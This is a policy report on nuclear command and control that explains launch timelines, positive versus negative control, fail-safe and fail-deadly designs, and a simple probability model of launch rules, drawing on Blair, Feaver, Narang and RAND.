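# Negative and positive control in nuclear command systems, and the automation of launch decisions

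## How a nuclear launch order is made and carried out

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements by which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, sends the order to the forces that hold them, and keeps anyone from using them without such an order. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that carry warnings to a leader and orders back to the forces. Every NC3 system also needs a rule for what happens when no order arrives. One possible rule is that no weapon is launched without an explicit order, and another is that a launch already in motion goes ahead unless someone orders a halt. This report calls the first rule positive control and the second negative control. Nuclear planners usually use these terms differently. For them, positive control is the assurance that weapons can always be used when ordered,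 as in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, and negative control is the prevention of accidental or unauthorised use. The choice between the two rules matters only when leaders are dead, links are down or time has run out.

This section uses the American system as its example because so much of the procedure is public. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the system, including early warning satellites, radars, ground and airborne command posts, and the land lines and satellite links between them. The system grew out of a 1955 project by the United States and Canada to build 57 radar stations around the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. Later programmes added to it piece by piece, with no overall design. The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without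 anyone else's agreement. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this sole authority to a National Security Council paper of 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024.

### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timetable of the launch decision, starting when Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the American silo-based missile.

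Within a minute, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a booster and sends the data to several warning teams at once. Some sit at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and others at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces. By minute 4, the teams must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, staff call the president and any advisers they can reach, which takes until about minute 9. The STRATCOM commander then has roughly a minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommend one. Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, and computers refine the predicted targets. The president deliberates until about minute 17. About ten other senior officials and commanders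 are supposed to be on the line by then, but Blair notes that they sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and speak only if the president asks them to.

The remaining steps are close to mechanical. The president names an option to the Pentagon war room, where officers demand an identification code before they act. By minute 20 they have sent a coded message, half the length of a tweet, directly to the submarines, silos and bombers. The message contains the option, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons and codes that prove the order is genuine. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* explains that crews compare the authentication codes with codes in their own safes. By minute 22 the silo crews have set the targets, unlocked the missiles and sent the launch signals, and the missiles leave over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to land between minutes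 27 and 30. American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

Unlock codes are meant to ensure that having a missile is not enough to fire it. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, and the codes in Blair's launch order do a similar job for the silo missiles. A crew that wanted to fire on its own would lack the code until an order supplied it. Such a lock protects against thieves and rogue crews but not against a mistaken order, which would carry valid codes. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The lock also makes the weapon unusable if everyone able to release the code is dead.

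Estimates of how long the president would have to decide depend on which steps are deducted from the incoming missiles' flight time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* starts with a flight time of just under thirty minutes and deducts only the launch process, which takes two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for a silo launch, or 18 for a submarine launch, to cover both warning and the president's decision. Blair's timetable gives the president about seven minutes after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* allows under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, assumes that confirming the attack takes longer, which leaves the president two or three minutes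 at best.

These figures assume missiles fired from silos on the far side of the Arctic. Submarines can fire from much closer. *MX Missile Basing*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 study for Congress, put the flight time from submarines near the American coast at 5 to 10 minutes to Washington and 8 to 15 minutes to the central United States. The table compares those times, and 30 minutes for a land-based missile, with Blair's steps.

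| Step | Latest minute in Blair's timetable | Minutes left, land-based missile | Minutes left, submarine missile on central US | Minutes left, submarine missile on Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects launch | 1 | 29 | 7–14 | 4–9 |
| Warning teams state confidence | 4 | 26 | 4–11 | 1–6 |
| President is on the line | 9 | 21 | 0–6 | 0–1 |
| STRATCOM briefing ends | 10 | 20 | 0–5 | 0 |
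| President decides | 17 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| War room has sent the order | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Silo crews send launch signals | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Last silo missile leaves | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Blair wrote his timetable for a land-based attack. Officers facing a submarine missile would move faster, but they would have to save a great deal of time, because at his pace a warhead could destroy Washington before the president had heard the options. The silos would probably still be intact at that point. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that Soviet submarines near the coast had neither the accuracy nor the numbers to destroy the silos, and expected their missiles to target command bunkers and communications instead. The land-based missiles aimed at the silos would still be at least 15 minutes away.

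### Launching on warning or waiting

In Blair's timetable, the United States launches its silo missiles after sensors report a Russian attack but before the Russian warheads land. This is called launch on warning. American officials also use the term "launch under attack", sometimes for the same thing and sometimes for a launch that waits for firmer confirmation. The alternative is to ride out the attack, wait for the first detonations, and retaliate with whatever survives.

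Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials have long disagreed about launch on warning, which means firing missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to do this. Around the same time, National Security Council staff objected that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile, so a launch on a false warning could not be undone. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it had to buy 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. The option entered the war plan in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, the defense secretary who backed it, thought it would make an attack on the silos look risky and unattractive to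 Moscow. William Odom, a White House aide, wanted it cancelled in 1979 because he did not trust the warning systems and because the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Under a directive from President Reagan, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use the option. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes readiness for a prompt launch as current policy.

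Odom's doubt concerned one of the two errors a warning system can make, which are raising a false alarm and missing a real attack. Blair expects, as an example of a missed attack, that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an analyst's choice between alerting a superior now, on thin evidence, and waiting for more signals, which leaves less time to respond.

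To guard against false alarms, current US doctrine permits launching silo-based missiles on warning only if satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles, have both detected the attack, according to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026). In an attack by land-based missiles, the satellites report at minute 1 and the radars at minute 10, so waiting for radar confirmation takes up nearly a third of the missiles' flight time.

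In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) drew on his time as commander of NORAD to describe four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. He worried about two of them, a launch in response to a false warning and a real attack that goes unanswered because the president doubted the warning. Having watched many exercises, he thought a president would very likely be uncertain while making the decision.

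### Why fear of decapitation favours speed

Both dangers would be less pressing if the president could wait. American weapons sit in hundreds of hardened silos, on bombers that can disperse and on submarines that no one can find, and Wright and Fetter can hardly imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of them. Far fewer people and command posts can order their use. An attack that kills the leaders or cuts the links through which they could order retaliation is called decapitation. Wright and Fetter list five sites as the likely highest priorities, including the White House, the Pentagon and STRATCOM's base in Nebraska, so an attacker might need only five warheads, or ten to allow for failures. Since only the president or a successor may order a nuclear strike, an enemy might hope to prevent or delay the use of the arsenal even while leaving most of it intact.

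A leader who doubts that the command system would survive a first strike has a reason to launch early. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) reconstructs the advice that people feared the military would give a Cold War president. The president would be told to launch immediately because the command system might not work after the first detonations, and a later reply would be weaker even if it did. Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, was not persuaded. He writes that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that the system would deliver massive retaliation even after a Soviet first strike. He would keep launch under attack only as an option at extreme alert, and thinks that a reply to a surprise attack could reasonably wait for many hours.

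His case depends on some legitimate authority surviving, which depends partly on the weapons' flight times. Wright and Fetter examine weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit before dropping on a target. A weapon fired openly from Russia would arrive in about 20 minutes, and radar would confirm the attack only at minute 15. They judge that the United States could still respond, although by Blair's figures the steps after the president's decision take five minutes on their own. An attack disguised as a satellite launch might give 4 to 9 minutes of warning, probably too little to move the president to safety. The attacker would run enormous risks and, they think, would try this only if it already expected an American strike. But they also warn that the capability's existence could lead states to shorten their decision times in a crisis.

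Winnefeld proposed separating the order from the launch. The president could order a response to begin some hours later and cancel it if the warning proved false, knowing that it would go ahead if the attack was real and nobody was left to cancel it. He conceded one remote risk, that the president might give the order in response to a false warning and then the president or the whole command system might be lost before anyone could cancel it.

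### Where machines can enter

Automation can enter this sequence at the warning stage, in the transmission of orders, or at the launch decision itself. It reached the warning stage in the late 1950s, when one of the first computer networks connected the centres that directed American fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, according to Cortino and Murphy. In Blair's timetable, computers predict where the warheads will fall. Transmission has been partly automatic for about as long. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, developed in 1961, was a device designed to ride on a missile and broadcast launch codes if leaders could not send their orders by other means.

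In 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment mentioned automating the launch decision itself as an extreme case. Planners could choose the response to a given kind of attack in advance and have it "wired into" the missile system. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) uses the common name "dead hand" for systems that could launch a counterattack after a surprise strike had killed a country's leaders.

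When a warning computer fails, it produces bad information, which a person can still disbelieve, as a Soviet duty officer did in 1983. A fault in transmission can garble an order or, worse, produce a false one, but crews check what they receive. If a machine makes the launch decision, nobody can catch its error before the launch. Warning and decision are less separate in practice than on paper, because a president with three minutes to decide has little except the machines' output to go on. Even so, decades of automated warning are a poor precedent for automated launch. Cortino and Murphy find that states have few norms on command systems that act without human input.

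Blair's timetable requires the president to be alive and able to communicate at minute 17. If a warhead from an enemy submarine hit Washington at minute 8, the president could be killed or cut off before giving an order, even though the silos were intact, the missile submarines were at sea, and the crews were at their consoles with the codes in their safes. This raises the question of what happens if no order arrives.

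## Positive and negative control: two meanings of the same words

By March 1958 the American bomber force had an answer to that question. If radar showed a possible attack, alert bombers took off, flew to a set point on the way to the Soviet Union and turned back unless they received a coded order to proceed. This is positive control. Under negative control, the crews would have flown on to their targets unless somebody recalled them. Both rules get the bombers off the ground before an attack can destroy them, and both give leaders more time to decide. They differ in what a crew does if it receives no order. The crew cannot tell whether leaders have decided against an attack, leaders are dead, or the radio has failed.

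### The Fail Safe procedure of 1958

The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force responsible for long-range nuclear attack. RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, set out the reasoning behind their instructions in *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). RAND's analysts thought SAC would react too slowly to a surprise attack. SAC's commander decided whether to prepare his aircraft for evacuation only after the air defence command had declared an alert. Alerts were so costly to the civilian economy that the air defence command could declare one only on clear evidence, and a well-planned attack would probably give none before the bombs fell. Under existing plans, an enemy bomber would arrive over a SAC base an average of 45 minutes after crossing the radar boundary.

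RAND proposed dividing the response into steps and requiring better evidence for those with more serious consequences. On a doubtful warning, crews could assemble, ready their aircraft and even take off with bombs aboard, because SAC could reverse these steps. Firing intercontinental missiles, or launching a strike that could not be recalled, was a final decision, and its cost was "the cost of World War III". SAC would have to accept some false alarms at the reversible steps, since a force that never responded to them might also respond too late to a real attack.

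Taking off with bombs aboard was a minor step only if the crews had the right instructions. RAND defined a fail-safe procedure as one in which bombers return to base after reaching a set point on the route unless they receive an order to continue. Without this procedure, the analysts wrote, the decision to take off "comes close to being a final decision". It would be final if the bombers could not be recalled. Even if they could, someone would have to realise in time that the alarm was false, and the recall message would have to reach every aircraft.

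Soviet missile tests in 1957 made the problem urgent. The official history *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how SAC came to keep about a third of its force loaded with bombs and fuel, with crews standing by, and drew up procedures for getting airborne within 15 minutes.

On 1 March 1958 the Air Force chief of staff instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency, under the Fail Safe procedure. He gave three reasons in the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*: the warning network gave too little notice, the country had no rapid way of reaching a decision, and there was no authority to launch the alert force. Officers briefed crews before take-off to turn round at a given point unless they received the "go" word. In tests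 over the previous few months, the word had reached 95% of the aircraft, and the chief of staff expected better communications to bring that close to 100%. His order made the take-off automatic, but the attack still required an explicit order. If he had instead told crews to fly on unless recalled, and a recall had also reached only 95% of the aircraft, the other 5% would have continued towards their targets after a false alarm.

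Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gives a contemporary account of the steps. When unidentified shapes appeared on American radar, SAC declared an alert, and its commander or a deputy chose a war plan and sent it to any or all of about 70 bases. The crews headed for a Fail Safe point that varied with the mission. SAC expected to learn whether the alarm was real long before they arrived, and to recall them if it was false. A crew that reached the point without coded orders to continue had to turn back. If the orders came, the crew had to check with base command, test the message and the radio frequency for signs of a decoy, and wait for a further confirming order. SAC could still recall the aircraft until it dropped its bombs. According to Time, no bomber sent up because of unidentified radar contacts had ever reached its Fail Safe point.

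Because SAC could still recall a bomber late in its flight, both rules could apply to the same mission. Under positive control, a crew turned back at the Fail Safe point unless it had received an order to attack. Once that order was confirmed, the crew was under negative control and continued to the target unless SAC recalled it. Describing a weapon as "under positive control" is therefore incomplete without stating which step requires an order.

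The chief of staff did not want to treat missiles the same way. He expected the future warning radars to pick up false targets, so officers would at first be unable to tell whether a missile attack was real. He was willing to launch bombers on such evidence because they could return, but he was not willing to launch missiles. A missile has no Fail Safe point and can be stopped only before launch. Under positive control, it stays on the ground until an order arrives. Negative control is still possible, but the waiting period has to come before the launch. Winnefeld's delayed order, which the president could cancel before it took effect, works this way.

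The memorandum also includes the claim that bombers could take off under Fail Safe "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. This is roughly true of the risk that a crew attacks because it has heard nothing, but aircraft carrying nuclear weapons can also crash. Burr's (2010) introduction to a National Security Archive collection of Air Force films describes a related programme, first tested in 1958, that kept armed B-52 bombers continuously in the air. It ended after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 spread radioactive debris. Soviet radar operators might also see bombers coming without knowing the crews' instructions. American leaders knew that such flights were visible, since according to Time they had put alert bombers into the air during the 1956 Suez crisis partly so that Soviet radar would detect them.

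SAC itself called the system "Positive Control". Crews on airborne alert stayed in their orbits until they received a "go-code", and regular messages that needed no reply kept them in contact with headquarters. The system depended on the crews' obedience, because no lock enforced it. Burr cites Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic device to stop its crew from arming and dropping the bombs, despite what some films had suggested.

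### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners and many scholars use the two terms in a sense tied to what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma, which he explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017). A nuclear state needs high assurance that it can always carry out a nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack, because an adversary that believed a clever first strike could disable the arsenal would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The state also needs high assurance that no weapon will ever go off by accident or without authorization, because a single detonation could start an escalation that nobody could stop.

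The American system has expensive features for each purpose. Robust communications and constant training help ensure that the president always has an option. For the other purpose, sensors inside a warhead prevent it from detonating unless it has gone through the spin and altitude changes of a real delivery, so a dropped warhead should not explode. Authentication codes serve the same aim, as did the permissive action links on weapons stationed near possible battlefields late in the Cold War.

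It is a dilemma because a measure that helps with one aim can harm the other. If leaders give lower commanders the authority and the means to launch, an enemy cannot disable the arsenal just by killing the leaders. But more people could then use a weapon without permission or in the confusion of battle. Locks reduce that risk but can cause the system to "fail impotent", Feaver's phrase for being unable to deliver a strike when leaders need one. He thinks the best balance depends on technology and on the state's adversaries. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third aim, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones.

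In his testimony, Feaver spoke of "always" and "never" rather than positive and negative control. Narang (2019) connects the two pairs of terms in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, which treats the balance between positive and negative control as a state's solution to the always/never problem and the permissive action link as the most commonly cited "negative control device". The Nautilus Institute used the same meaning in 2026 when analysing STRATCOM's rules for testing its forces. Those rules require an estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to carry it out. They also set a standard for the radio link between airborne command posts and the missile silos: 99% connectivity is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable.

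SAC's 1958 test of the "go" word measured something similar. Its 95% success rate would count as evidence about "positive control" in the Nautilus Institute's sense, although SAC used that name for the rule under which the other 5% returned home. It is clearer to call Feaver's two aims the always requirement and the never requirement, and to keep "positive control" and "negative control" for the rules about what happens without an order.

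### Where the two usages clash

If every weapon in an arsenal has a coded lock and only the president can release the codes, the arsenal is strong in negative control in Narang's vocabulary, because the locks prevent unauthorised use. But it follows the rule of positive control, because no weapon can be launched without an explicit order. A machine that retaliates after losing contact with the country's leaders, unless somebody stops it, follows the rule of negative control. Narang's terms would place it on the side of positive control, because its purpose is to make sure that retaliation always happens.

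Despite these examples, a reader cannot always translate between the two meanings by swapping the words. The always and never requirements are aims, and a state can do well or badly at both. Better radio links, for instance, can make a valid order more likely to arrive without making an unauthorised launch any easier. Narang's ideal system would enable the highest authority to use a weapon at the moment of decision and prevent its use at all other times. The two rules are alternatives, because at any one step the absence of a message either stops the weapon or lets it go ahead.

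Swapping the terms gives the wrong answer for SAC's bombers. They followed the rule of positive control, but they were only partly strong in "negative control" as Narang uses it. The procedure prevented a lost message from causing an attack, but the bombers had no lock to stop a crew determined to attack without orders. The table gives translations for the phrases that cause the most confusion.

| Phrase and source | What it means there | Term used here |
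|---|---|---|
| "Positive Control", SAC's name, in Burr | Bombers attack only after a go-code | Positive control |
| "Fail safe", in RAND and the U.S. Air Force memorandum | Bombers turn back at a set point without an order | Positive control |
| "Positive control", in Narang and the Nautilus Institute | Weapons work whenever leaders order their use | Always requirement |
| "Negative control", in Narang | Nobody can use weapons by accident or without authority | Never requirement |
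| "Fail impotent", in Feaver | Leaders need the weapons and cannot use them | Failure of the always requirement |
| "Fail deadly", in Narang | The people holding the weapons can use them after central orders stop | Delegative control; negative control only if the launch goes ahead by itself |

When an author doesn't define the terms, the context usually makes their meaning clear. They probably refer to the never requirement in a discussion of accidents, theft and rogue officers, and to the rule in a discussion of recalling or halting a launch.

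### Who is able to launch

Assertive systems keep the ability to launch with the top leadership, while delegative systems pass it to lower-level commanders. This distinction concerns who can launch, whereas positive and negative control concern what happens when no message comes. Delegation is easily confused with negative control because Narang links assertive systems with forces that fail safe and delegative systems with forces that fail deadly.

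British missile submarines show that delegative control differs from automatic launch. According to Narang, they carry everything needed to launch their weapons, so the crew could fire even after losing contact with the government. But the missiles do not launch themselves when contact is lost, and someone on board still has to give the order. SAC's airborne bombers were similar. Narang counts them as highly delegated because the crews were physically able to drop their bombs, but their instructions were to keep circling until they received a code.

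Negative control can also exist without delegation. In Winnefeld's proposal, no subordinate gains the authority to start a nuclear war, but if the president dies after giving the order, the response goes ahead.

Predelegation is easy to confuse with negative control because it exists for the same emergency. A president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, such as an attack that leaves no time to consult Washington. Feaver and Geers point out that this cannot work if a coded lock blocks the launch. The commander must have everything needed to give a launch order that subordinates will accept as genuine. But he must still decide whether to give it, and he may judge that the warning is false or that the stated circumstances have not arisen. Under negative control, the launch would go ahead without that decision.

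Narang mainly argues that labeling a whole state assertive or delegative is too simple. Every state must at some point give the ability to launch to the people who fire the weapons, but states differ in whether they do so in peacetime, early in a crisis or deep into a war. A state could therefore become much more delegative during a crisis while its commanders still waited for an explicit order.

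### What a fault does

"Fail-safe" and "fail-deadly" describe the result of a fault. A fail-safe system leaves the weapons unused when something breaks, while a fail-deadly system makes retaliation possible, or certain, when the links to the leadership break. If the fault is a lost message, positive control is fail-safe and negative control is fail-deadly, which is why the two pairs of terms often seem interchangeable.

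They differ when other faults occur. The plot of *Fail-Safe*, the 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, begins when attack orders are accidentally sent to SAC bombers. The crews are following positive control exactly, because they have received an explicit order. The procedure stops them from attacking without an order, but it doesn't protect against a false one. SAC's extra checks on the message and the radio frequency were meant to guard against false orders.

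Conversely, a system can follow the rule of negative control and still be fail-safe against a power cut. An example would be an automatic launcher that fires after a countdown unless somebody halts it, but whose firing circuit is disabled by a loss of electrical power.

Narang's use of "fail deadly" is broader still, because it covers forces that are able to fire without central orders. His main example is Pakistan's Nasr, a short-range missile for use against invading Indian troops. He expects Pakistan to keep tight control of these weapons in peacetime and to prepare them for use early in a crisis, perhaps with few physical safeguards left. If India then cut the communications, the crews could still fire. This is fail-deadly in Narang's sense, but it is not negative control, because the missiles are not launched unless a crew chooses to launch them.

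### People in, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation use three phrases to describe a person's place in a system. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until that person approves, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts and nobody can intervene. These phrases appear throughout the debate about nuclear automation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), for example, contrasts the demand that a human stay in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons with the argument for automated systems like the Soviet Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand.

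A human in the loop applies something like positive control to a machine, and a human on the loop applies something like negative control. But neither kind of control requires a machine. If SAC had told its crews to fly on unless recalled, that would have been negative control without automation, because people would have flown the aircraft, listened to the radio and dropped the bombs.

Positive control can also exist without a human decision to go to war. If a computer classified sensor data as an attack and sent bombers a valid go-code, the crews would have an explicit order and would follow their procedure correctly, although no person had chosen to attack. A promise that weapons will launch only on an explicit order therefore doesn't guarantee a human decision unless it also specifies that a person must give the order. This requirement matters because people can catch mistakes as well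 as make them. Feaver told the Senate that engineers had for decades been able to remove people from the launch sequence altogether, but that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that doing so would be extremely foolhardy.

The difference between being "on" and "out of" the loop may disappear in the emergency that negative control is designed for. An officer who can halt an automatic launch is on the loop only while he is alive and has a working link to the machine. If an attack kills him or cuts the link, the launch continues and nobody can stop it.

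### Command by negation

Under the US Navy's practice of command by negation, subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. The practice developed because ships operated far apart with poor communications, and a captain who waited for permission might act too late. *Mission Command and the United States Navy* (Schaub, 2017) describes how naval doctrine links it to decentralised operations, in which a commander sets out an intention and trusts subordinates to carry it out. Joint doctrine for all the services treats command by negation as equivalent to "mission command", the Army's term for a similar approach. Schaub, an Army major, disagrees, arguing that the two are not the same just because both let subordinates act independently.

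Command by negation resembles negative control because in both the superior must speak up to prevent an action. But under command by negation, the subordinate decides what to do. A ship's captain who hears nothing from the admiral may fire at an approaching aircraft, follow it or leave it alone. Under negative control, a particular launch is already in motion and continues unless the superior stops it. A bomber crew told to attack a named target unless recalled would be under negative control, with almost none of the captain's freedom to choose.

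The Navy lets a captain take an admiral's silence as permission to act against an aircraft, but it does not extend this freedom to its nuclear missiles. In Blair's timetable, American submarines fire only after they have received a coded launch order.

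## What each rule does when an order does not arrive

Positive and negative control lead to different results only when a leader's decision fails to take effect. A simple model illustrates the size of the difference, but its figures do not describe any real arsenal.

### A model with two probabilities

Suppose an alarm has sounded and one person must decide whether to launch. Let h be the chance that this person decides correctly, which means to launch if the attack is real and not to launch if the alarm is false. Let m be the chance that the decision takes effect in time. It may not if the person dies, the link breaks or time runs out.

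Under positive control, a false alarm leads to a launch only if the person wrongly decides to launch and the order gets through. The chance of both is (1 − h)m. Under negative control, the missiles launch unless the person rightly decides to stop them and the order to halt gets through, so the chance of a launch is 1 − hm.

Let h be the probability that the person decides correctly, and m the probability that the decision gets through. After a real attack, positive control produces retaliation only if the person decides to launch and the order gets through, which has probability hm. Negative control produces retaliation unless the person wrongly calls a halt and the halt gets through, so the probability of retaliation is 1 − (1 − h)m. In the table, h is 0.98, and a fairly reliable system is compared with one in which half of all decisions fail to take effect.

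| Situation | Rule | Chance of launch | If m = 0.95 | If m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Positive control | (1 − h)m | 1.9% | 1% |
| False alarm | Negative control | 1 − hm | 6.9% | 51% |
| Real attack | Positive control | hm | 93.1% | 49% |
| Real attack | Negative control | 1 − (1 − h)m | 98.1% | 99% |

In both situations, a launch is more likely under negative control by 1 − m, which is 5 percentage points when m is 0.95 and 50 points when m is 0.5. The rules give different results only when a decision doesn't take effect, in which case forces never launch under positive control and always launch under negative control. Switching to negative control therefore raises the chances of retaliation and of a mistaken launch by the same amount. With links poor enough that m is 0.5, retaliation becomes almost certain, but a false alarm has close to an even chance of causing a launch.

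The gap does not depend on h. If officers come to trust a warning computer too readily, a tendency called automation bias, h may fall after a false alarm, which would make mistaken launches more common under both rules. Better judgement therefore makes a command system safer, but it does not determine which rule the system should follow.

Two of the model's simplifications matter in practice. It uses the same m for a launch order and a halt, although a launch order must carry codes and convince crews it is genuine, while a designer could make a halt much easier to send. It also treats h and m as independent, although spending another minute checking the evidence raises h and lowers m. A leader who takes too long loses the chance to retaliate under positive control, or to stop the launch under negative control. Winnefeld's delayed order eases this tradeoff by leaving hours to cancel it.

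### When silence is evidence of an attack

A real attack can kill leaders and destroy links, while a false alarm does neither. The chance that a decision takes effect should therefore be lower in a real attack (m_real) than in a false alarm (m_false). Negative control adds 1 − m_real to the chance of retaliation and 1 − m_false to the chance of a mistaken launch.

Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, V the value of assured retaliation and C the cost of a mistaken launch. Negative control pays only if:

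p(1 − m_real)V > (1 − p)(1 − m_false)C

The term p(1 − m_real) on the left is the chance that the attack is real and the decision fails to take effect, and (1 − p)(1 − m_false) on the right is the chance that the alarm is false and the decision fails to take effect. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an attack is under way, given that no decision has got through. The case for negative control therefore depends on silence being good evidence of an attack, and that evidence must be stronger the more C exceeds V.

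Suppose 10 out of 10,000 alarms are real. If half of all decisions fail to arrive during a real attack, 5 real alarms end in silence. If 5% fail to arrive during false alarms, about 500 false alarms end in silence too. Only about 1 silent alarm in 100 is then real, so negative control is worthwhile only if V is at least 100 times C. If the links failed in only 1 false alarm in 1,000, about 10 false alarms would end in silence, and V would need to be only twice C. If an attack did not affect the links, silence would give no information about whether an alarm was real.

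A state would want negative control because it expects its communication links to fail in war, but the rule is tolerable only if those links almost never fail in peacetime.

American warning officers have treated a loss of signal as possible evidence of attack before. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Blair's account of how NORAD came to worry that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained sensor outage. In a crisis, NORAD would have counted an outage as a positive sign of attack. Yet Blair's figures suggest that outages were about as frequent as routine missile alerts, which ran from dozens to hundreds a year, so most must have had innocent causes. The Soviet Perimeter is the best-known system to use lost contact with the leadership in a similar way, although The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic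 "Dead Hand" Trigger* notes that people still dispute how automated it is.

A single fault could also cause both a false alarm and a loss of communication. A power failure or a cyberattack might put false data into a warning computer and cut the telephone lines to the people who could correct it. An engineer who estimated m_false from ordinary days would miss this, because the same fault that caused the false alarm would also make the links fail.

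The inequality also treats p as fixed, which leaves out deterrence. An enemy who knows that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation has less reason to try, so negative control might make real attacks rarer. It might also make them more likely, if a rival feared an automatic launch and struck first. If negative control does deter attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false, and each one becomes a worse reason to launch. A calculation about a single alarm does not include the benefit of the attacks that were deterred. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* raises a related difficulty for efforts to reduce nuclear risk in general, because deterrence depends on the risk that any nuclear use could escalate.

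### How reliably orders get through

STRATCOM's testing rules come closest to an official measurement of m. According to the Nautilus Institute, the rules require an estimate that runs from the transmission of an order to the release of the weapon and counts only what crews do within the time limit. The estimate includes decoding, authentication and any permissive action links, but not the steps before transmission, such as reaching the president and getting a decision, which take up most of Blair's timetable.

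Each service chooses its own statistical method, subject to STRATCOM's approval, so the results may not be comparable. STRATCOM uses the results to find weaknesses but leaves them out when it calculates the chance that a weapon will reach its target. The actual figures are secret, but the Nautilus Institute gives a hypothetical example of the effect. If a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85% of the time, the chance of both is 76.5%.

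The public evidence suggests that the links to the nuclear forces work very well in peacetime. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost connectivity with the forces in 27 months. But there have been lapses. Barrett and colleagues mention that 50 land-based missiles lost communication with their controllers for 45 minutes on 23 October 2010. No attack was under way, so a system that treated 45 minutes of silence as proof of an attack would have been wrong.

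The president's advisers can be harder to reach than the missiles. Blair's article for the Arms Control Association adds that sometimes none of them joined an emergency conference, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. The president can give an order without advisers, so these failures do not lower m directly, but they may lower h.

Nobody can measure m_real in the same way. The Nautilus Institute quotes a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, who argued that wartime connectivity has no single probability because it changes from hour to hour. Nuclear explosions disturb the atmosphere and block radio signals. Aircraft fly in and out of range, batteries run down and generators run out of fuel, but some broken links may come back. Crews would also depart from their peacetime procedures, so exercises are a poor guide to the system's wartime behavior.

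Carter's argument weakens any case for negative control that relies on a precise value of m_real. It also means that the length of the silence matters. Temporary faults tend to clear, so an order that fails to get through in the first half hour might arrive hours later, and a long silence is better evidence of destruction than a short one. A system that launched after ten minutes without contact would make far more mistakes than one that launched after two days, even though both follow the same rule.

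### Launch votes in Minuteman

The American Minuteman force requires an explicit order, but its launch controls also include a small element of negative control. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two, and each centre can send commands to all 50 missiles. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that both crew members must turn their switches together to send one "launch vote", and that a launch requires votes from two crews. The second vote can also come from an aircraft, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

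Any crew can send an inhibit command to stop a launch that it believes is unauthorised, but several crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. The design therefore guards against crews that fire without orders or refuse to fire when ordered.

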